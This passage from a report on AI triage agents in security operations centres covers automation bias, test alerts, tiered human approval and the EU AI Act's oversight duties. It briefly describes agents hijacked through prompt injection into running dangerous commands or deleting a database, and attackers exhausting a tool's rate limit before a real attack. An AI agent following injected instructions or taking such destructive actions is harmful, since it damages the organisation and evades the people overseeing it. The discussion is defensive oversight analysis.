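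Grouping related alerts loses less information than deleting them. The 1,101 alerts from the centre's hijacked database server could have appeared as one case that still listed every alert. But wrong grouping can hide a true alert in a case that someone has already judged harmless. A SOC can reduce this risk by reopening the case whenever a new kind of alert is added, though this will bring back some of the interruptions.

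### Getting people to think before they accept

One way to reduce automation bias is to ask for a person's judgement before showing the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared such designs, called cognitive forcing, with ordinary explanations. Its 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. One design required an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

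Such designs can make people too sceptical. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays to read with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. They found the AI less useful, although the extra step did not slow them down.

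Asking for an independent judgement might well slow an analyst down. The radiologists had to examine each picture anyway, but a SOC buys a triage agent so that analysts don't have to investigate every alert from scratch. Doing this for every alert would remove most of the time saved. It makes more sense for a random sample of alerts, and for decisions that would do serious damage if they were wrong.

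Managers can also insert test alerts with known answers. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the image was a test. The tests measure attention and also make threats appear more often, which seems to help people spot them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

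Test alerts take up analysts' time, and estimating one person's catch rate accurately requires many of them. An analyst who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. At ten minutes each, those 20 tests take more than three hours. Analysts may resent being tested in secret, and an analyst who has just seen several tests could dismiss a real attack as another test. Managers can avoid some resentment by announcing the programme in advance and using the results to improve the alerts rather than to punish people.

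Showing analysts evidence they can verify quickly, like the screenshots at the university SOC, is the least objectionable of these remedies because it adds no steps to their work.

### Where the remedies conflict

Reducing the number of alerts helps analysts concentrate, but somebody has to check what the filter removed. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts a day, one of them true, and an analyst rechecks 50 at random. The analyst has a 5% chance of seeing the true one each day, so finding one mistake would take 20 days on average. Sampling reveals common errors much more readily than rare ones. Sending recorded attacks through the agent would measure its misses much faster, but only for kinds of attack the SOC has on file.

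Human approval has a similar weakness. It can stop a hijacked agent, but most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Removing human approval ends the fatigue but lets an attacker trigger the response, as with the databases that Defender deleted. It is better to decide for each kind of response whether a person must approve it, because neither automating everything nor requiring approval for everything works well. The table shows one possible division.

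| Response | Damage if the alert is false | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise an alert's priority | A few minutes of an analyst's time | The tool |
| Disconnect one laptop for half an hour | One person's lost work | The tool, up to an hourly limit |
| Lock an administrator's account | May stop the people who would respond to an attack | A person, after seeing the evidence |
| Delete a database | Possibly permanent | A person, after a separate check and a backup |

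If an agent proposes 200 actions a day and only four are in the last two rows, a person has time to read all four carefully.

Reversible responses also make induced false alarms less valuable to an attacker. In the earlier example, tricking the scanner into deleting a $2 million database wiped out the $1.75 million benefit of a year's automatic blocking. If the scanner could only take the database offline, and an hour offline cost $5,000, an hour-long outage would reduce that benefit to $1.745 million.

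Attackers can also adapt to this division. An attacker who knows that the tool disconnects at most ten laptops an hour could set off false alarms on ten laptops before attacking an eleventh, which would stay connected. The tool should therefore alert a person when it reaches the limit, which means keeping some of the night shifts that automation was supposed to replace.

### What the law and official guidance require

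The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Under Article 14, in the text published by the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the makers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret that output correctly
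- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who has seen the first one's answer adds little. The law makes exceptions for police and border authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate.

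None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

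Most SOC tools will probably never fall under Article 14. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it serves as a safety component, and recital 55 of the original Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The amendment also narrows "safety component" to systems whose makers intend them to protect people's health and safety or property. An agent that triages a retailer's alerts does not fit either description, even if its analysts over-trust it.

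Even where Article 14 applies, awareness is a weak remedy. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that Article 14 places the duty mainly on the maker, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. They want the coming standards to draw on research about how people work with AI. A standard could require makers to report how often users accept deliberately wrong outputs, which would be easier to enforce than awareness.

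National cyber agencies have focused more on limiting damage. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never be able to remove prompt injection completely, and advised them to restrict what a system can do when an injection succeeds. In the same month, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published principles for AI in industrial control systems. They called for human oversight and a safe way to fail, and advised against letting language models make safety decisions. This guidance is voluntary, but it covers many organisations that Article 14 does not, and a SOC can follow most of it by withholding permissions.
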